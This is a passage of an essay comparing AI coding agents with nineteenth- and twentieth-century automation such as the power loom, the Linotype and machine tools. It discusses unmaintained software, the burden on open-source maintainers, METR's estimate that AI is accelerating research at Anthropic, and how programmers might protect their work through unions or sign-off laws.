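### New apps and unpaid maintainers

The closest thing to unsold clothes is probably an app that nobody opens. Many of the new apps that Demirer and colleagues counted probably have few users, since total usage did not grow. *Fast Software* describes popular tools that attract dozens of near-identical, unmaintained copies within days. It also suggests a comparison with self-publishing. Once anyone could publish a book, writers found it easy to produce one but hard to get noticed. If software is similar, a good program can fail because nobody finds it among the others, and both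 its maker and the people who would have used it lose out.

The burden on open-source projects is more direct. Their maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which outside contributions to accept. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and Santos, 2026) analyses a panel discussion at Oregon State University in which participants described maintainers receiving large volumes of AI-assisted changes and bug reports. Many look plausible, so a person has to read them carefully before rejecting them, and some projects have begun to close reports to cope. One discussion cannot show how common this is, but a contributor can produce in five minutes something that takes a maintainer an hour to check.

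People still do much of the work on agents' code after a project accepts it. Xia and Miller found that humans made more than half of the bug fixes to code written by agents. In months after agents' share of a project's code had grown by ten percentage points, the odds that a human's commit was a bug fix were nearly 9% higher. Agents' share and human bug fixes could rise together for other reasons, such as a rush to finish a release.

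### Temporary by design or permanent by neglect

Programmers have always written code they meant to throw away, such as a script to convert one batch of files or a mock-up to show a customer. AI agents make such code cheaper and let other office workers write it too. Whoever makes the program pays for it and gets the benefit. If nobody else uses it and it handles no private data, it does little harm when it breaks, and there is no reason to write it well. An increase in such programs is not a sign of decline, just as thicker newspapers were not.

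Replacing software that people rely on is less attractive than the price of code suggests. *Disposable Software* says that an AI model can write, for under $100, a simple business application that used to cost $5,000 to $50,000. It expects the result to be generic and very hard to maintain, but good enough for many firms. Suppose a small firm replaces its booking program every year for $100, and each time staff spend another $2,000 worth of time checking the new version, moving the customer records and learning how the program works. Over five years the firm spends $10,500, or $10,000 if the code is free. If it could keep the old program running for $500 a year, it would spend $2,500. Seth's Blog makes the related point that even when code is cheap, a competitor with newer software has trouble luring people away from an organisation at the centre of their network.

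People often avoid both costs by continuing to use a program without maintaining it, so software written as a stopgap becomes permanent. The best-known example is the year 2000 problem. In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, and many assumed their programs would be replaced long before 2000. Firms and governments kept the programs, and in the 1990s they spent, by the usual estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting the dates.

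In that case, the organisations that had saved the memory mostly paid for the repairs themselves. Neglected AI-written programs may instead cause problems for other people. The employee who made a useful tool in an afternoon may have left by the time it fails, and a colleague who has never seen the code has to work out what it did. If it leaks data, the customers suffer. Loy asks who will maintain software that no one owns, and compares the accumulated shortcuts in such code to pollution. Unlike a clothing dump, these shortcuts are invisible from outside, and a manager who sees a program working has no easy way to tell whether anyone still understands it.

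## Where does the comparison break down?

Coding agents differ from textile and printing machines in ways that could make the past a poor guide. A power loom or a Linotype did a narrow task, took decades to spread, and was not used to design its successors. Programmers also build labour-saving tools for a living, which few of the workers displaced by the earlier machines had done.

### One task or the whole job

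The power loom still needed a weaver to change its bobbins, and American looms began to change their own only in the 1890s. Textile workers therefore had decades to adjust to each division of labour before the next machine changed it. An AI agent already does some of the planning, coding, testing and debugging of a program, and many firms use a second agent to review the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this range matters less than it seems. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody has checked and will answer for. In their view, AI has compressed execution, but no improvement in capability will remove the other two parts. Once AI can make a decision reliably, every firm can get it cheaply, so people turn to harder decisions that might still give them an advantage. Society can also require, through law and custom,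 that a human team answer for the product. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

They also conclude that even instant, perfect execution would change little, citing studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. That conclusion holds only at the bottom of the range. Removing coding would raise output per programmer by about a tenth if it takes 9% of their time, but to 2.6 times its old level if it takes 61%. Their "execution" also includes design, so it must take up a larger share of the work than coding alone does.

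Agents have also moved into delivery, which in Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme includes testing and maintenance. They now run tests and fix what fails. AI reviewers have improved quickly in 2026, and at the company that doubled its output, people review a smaller share of the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of open-source developers' sessions with agents, in which people asked for help understanding existing code more often than for new code (19% of requests versus 13%). They take this as a sign of how much work there is besides writing code. But it also shows developers using agents to help them understand code, which the essay treats as the human's part.

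The argument about accountability is harder to answer, because a firm cannot sue or dismiss a program. Somebody must therefore answer for the software, but this does not determine how many people the firm needs. One crane operator is responsible for loads that once took a gang of labourers to move. If an engineer who used to answer for her own code now answers for the work of ten agents, the firm still has a human in charge but needs fewer engineers for each program. The case against large job losses then depends on demand for software, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to grow a great deal.

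*Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) describes a deliberately extreme scenario in which firms write down their whole way of working as instructions for agents. The agents then build and update programs directly from customers' requests, and the remaining engineers maintain the instructions. A few companies with good systems might serve everyone, and the industry could shrink.

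They asked four senior practitioners about this. Three rated it entirely plausible, and one of those three said new products at their firm were already built this way. The fourth, who leads AI engineering in the car industry, doubted that engineers could ever write down everything they know. Three of the four had jobs specifically in AI, so the sample probably leans towards optimism about the technology.

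A machine can sometimes do a job without the skill a person needs for it, though the objection about written instructions has some merit. The power loom beat the thread more evenly than a good hand weaver, even though nobody had ever described in words how weavers judged the force of each blow.

### Time to adjust

| Machine | Early in its spread | In wide use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | 2,400 in Britain in 1813 | 225,000 in the mid-1840s | About 30 years |
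| Linotype | Fewer than 100 in the US and Canada in 1888 | About 7,500 at the end of 1903 | About 15 years |
| Coding agents | Main products released in early 2025 | 90% of surveyed developers using them weekly by early summer 2026 | Under a year and a half |

Manufacturers had to build, ship and install every loom. Burgess, in *Technological Change and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*, describes how the country's small engineering workshops could not expand fast enough to meet the demand for power looms after 1825. Specialist firms had to emerge to make textile machinery. A new AI model, by contrast, reaches every subscriber on the day of its release because another copy costs almost nothing, though running it still takes a lot of computing power.

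Abilities have improved so fast that forecasts go out of date within weeks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who soon afterwards joined METR, predicted the best model's score on METR's measure of task length at the end of the year. Her middle guess was 24 hours, when the leading model could manage about five. A model released only two and a half months after that one reached about 12, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That 12-hour figure was rough, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models were getting harder to measure.

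Speed matters because trades often shrink gently, as people retire and fewer young ones join. Suppose 4% of programmers leave the occupation each year, which is roughly what the American projections imply, and firms replace none of them. After fifteen years the trade would be 46% smaller without any dismissals. After two years it would be only 8% smaller, so firms that wanted to cut further would have to dismiss people. The handloom weavers' numbers fell by about 11% a year between 1835 and 1845, much faster than retirement alone could explain.

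Job guarantees like those New York's printers won in 1974 would also cost more in a trade with younger workers. The last printers at the *Washington Post* left about 26 years after their own agreement, but a similar promise to a 25-year-old programmer might have to last forty years.

Retraining is riskier for programmers than it was for hand compositors because the tools are changing faster. A hand compositor who moved to the Linotype was slow for several weeks, but newspapers paid for the new skill until the 1970s. Demand for paste-up skills lasted perhaps twenty years. Programmers who learned in 2023 to work with an assistant that finished their lines of code had to learn by 2026 to direct agents that wrote whole changes. A year-long course could easily teach a way of working that employers abandon before the course ends. Skills that take longer to learn, such as judging a design or working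 out what a customer needs, look safer, though they may not last either.

However, a tool can spread much faster than it changes the work. Programmers took up AI faster than almost any other group, yet the United States still has more developers than before. Much of the power loom's slow progress also came from the time it took to make the machine work well.

But the weavers' history is also a reason not to read too much into small early changes in employment. Their numbers fell only slowly for fifteen years after the power loom had caught up with them, and then collapsed. Their pay had fallen long before that, which has not happened to programmers. Agents became good enough to do a day's work less than a year ago, so we can't yet learn much from the number of programming jobs.

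### Machines that help to build machines

Some nineteenth-century machines helped to make others, though looms did not design looms. In the early engineering workshops, men shaped iron with a chisel and a file. Burgess reports that the steam-engine makers Boulton and Watt worked to a tolerance of three-eighths of an inch. Machine tools later cut metal accurately with little manual work. By 1856, according to the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth, the planing machine had cut the cost of levelling a square foot of cast iron from 12 shillings to a penny. Factories used machine tools to make locomotives, textile machinery and more machine tools.

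These tools made a design cheaper to build, but people still had to come up with the design. AI models write much of the code used to train their successors and can run some of the experiments, so a better model may speed up the development of the next one.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of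 the current acceleration.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure was an index that combines scores on many tests. For Anthropic's models, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

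Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word that it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, which is the point that matters most for forecasts. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased them towards finding it.

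Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, to at least twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had done so by July. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

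Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the effect on researchers from a public figure, an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can partly replace other work, for example when a team tries ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to try.

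The Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one for inputs that can partly replace each other, gives a 2.83-fold gain in research output (8 to the power of one half). Every model in the note, published by METR (2026), gives a gain of more than twofold. But all of them assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa. The assumption looks optimistic because, across the wider industry, the amount of code has grown far more than the amount of finished software.

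METR's result concerns one company that sells the technology, and mostly tasks with clear right answers, unlike deciding what a hospital's booking system should do. Still, the result weakens any forecast for programmers that depends on a present limit of AI, such as its trouble with large, old programs. Hand weavers in 1820 could watch the power loom get faster by a few per cent a year, but a programmer who relies on such a limit today may have much less warning.

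### Are programmers more like the loom-makers?

Goedecke thinks that programmers who compare themselves to the Luddites are more like the mechanics who built the power looms. Almost all commercial software is valuable because it does something that a firm once paid a person to do, and programmers have helped to eliminate typing pools, travel agencies and typesetting companies. Goedecke adds that the mechanics then lost their own skilled work to better machines, and that their strike of 1852 collapsed after four months, partly because people saw them as hypocrites.

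In one respect the parallel is closer than Goedecke makes it, because machine-making was itself mechanised. The trouble began at Hibbert and Platt of Oldham, a textile-machinery maker with more than 1,500 employees. The industry's first craftsmen, the millwrights, could draw a design, forge the parts and fit them together, and earned seven shillings a day. In 1841 a Salford machine-maker told Parliament that a labourer on 12 to 14 shillings a week could work a planing machine. Employers still needed skilled men to set up the machines, but fewer of them.

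The rest of the story differs from Goedecke's version. Burgess, in *Trade Union Policy and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*, describes a lock-out by employers. The new Amalgamated Society of Engineers told its members in London and Lancashire to refuse piecework and regular overtime from 1 January 1852. Within ten days, many of the larger firms had shut their gates. The demand to take unapprenticed "illegal men" off the machines came from the workers at Hibbert and Platt, and the union's national leaders had disowned it the previous May. The employers' association still told the public that it was union policy, and *The Times* believed the claim. Burgess attributes the lack of public sympathy to the idea that workers wanted to dictate how owners used their property, and does not mention hypocrisy. *The Origins of the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry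 Reconsidered* points out that historians still disagree about the causes of the lock-out.

The union lost mainly because it ran out of money. The lock-out put several thousand skilled men and about 10,000 unapprenticed workers out of work, and the union could not win unless all of them held out. It spent £63,000 in six months and took in £44,000. Meanwhile the toolmaker James Nasmyth promoted labourers into the vacant jobs and installed more automatic machines. By the end of April the men had gone back, after being required to sign a promise to leave the union.

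Most seem to have ignored the promise. The union had about 11,000 members when the dispute began and more than 30,000 by the late 1860s. Machines broke up the millwright's all-round craft, but the engineering industry kept growing and still needed skilled men for narrower jobs. Goedecke's claim that machines had automated the mechanics away is therefore too strong.

As a moral argument, Goedecke's point also doesn't apply to many of the people who are losing out, because the essay exempts anyone who has not profited from automation. The hiring figures suggest that most of the losses have fallen on beginners, who have not yet automated anybody's job.

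### Could programmers control the machine?

The skilled men at Hibbert and Platt wanted to keep all work on the planing, slotting, shaping and boring machines for themselves. American typographers made the same demand about the Linotype in 1889 and largely got their way. Two things explain much of the difference in outcome.

The mechanics asked for work on the machines too late. The firm's owner told them that they had given up the machines years before, and their delegates admitted that mechanics had once been reluctant to work them. By 1851 labourers were running the machines all over the country. The mechanics' skill also mattered less than the printers', because a self-acting machine could run for half an hour or more without attention, while a Linotype produced much more type with a trained printer at the keys.

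Programmers have avoided the mechanics' first mistake, since they were the first to use coding agents. The shift in hiring towards experience also suggests that, for now, agents do better work for people who know what they are doing. But the printers had advantages that programmers lack. A New York newspaper had to set its type in New York, in the few hours before printing, and could not easily replace typesetters who walked out. Software can be written anywhere, and anyone with a subscription can run an agent. Many office workers already do, so a union rule that only trained programmers may use agents would be almost impossible to enforce.

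Few programmers belong to a union in any case. American software developers earn well over twice the median wage, and for most of the past twenty years an unhappy one could simply change jobs. Where software and game workers have organised, they have won protections of a more modest kind:

- In December 2023 some 300 game testers at ZeniMax, which belongs to Microsoft, agreed terms on AI. The company must tell the union if AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. The contract they ratified in 2025 kept protections on AI. They belong to the Communications Workers of America, the union that the typographers had joined.
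- Actors who perform in video games struck for almost a year from July 2024. Their new contract requires companies to get consent before making a digital copy of a performer.
- The software staff of the *New York Times*, about 600 people, won their first contract in December 2024 after a week's strike. It stops the paper from dismissing individuals without good reason, but it is no equivalent of the lifetime guarantee that the paper gave its printers in 1974.

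The actors' agreement is the strongest on AI, but programmers would find it hard to copy because a company needs an actor's own voice or face, while a programmer's code usually belongs to the employer already. Programmers could more easily adopt the testers' right to notice and bargaining. It gives workers time and a chance to negotiate retraining, though the company still makes the decision.

*The loom-maker's luddism* proposes that programmers seek ownership rather than control of the job. The essay's author trained in software, could not find work in it, and now packs meat in a grocery store, but still has no patience with programmers who want to protect their trade at everyone else's expense. The essay suggests worker-owned software firms using AI models that anyone can download and run. This is more practical for programmers than it would have been for weavers, because a small group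 of programmers can start a firm with very little money, while weavers could hardly have bought a mill. But the programmers would still rely on others to make the models, and they would have to find customers who can use agents themselves.

A more promising way to copy the printers might be to control who approves the work instead of who runs the machine. The law could require a qualified person to examine and sign off software for hospitals, cars or payments, much as many places require a licensed engineer to sign the plans for a bridge. Narayanan and Kapoor support laws that keep people accountable for AI's work, mainly for safety. Such a rule would also protect jobs, and inspectors could check that firms followed it, which they couldn't do with a rule about who may type a request to an agent. It would help people who were already qualified the most. Beginners would gain only if the law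 also made firms train them, which would be needed to replace the present engineers when they retire.
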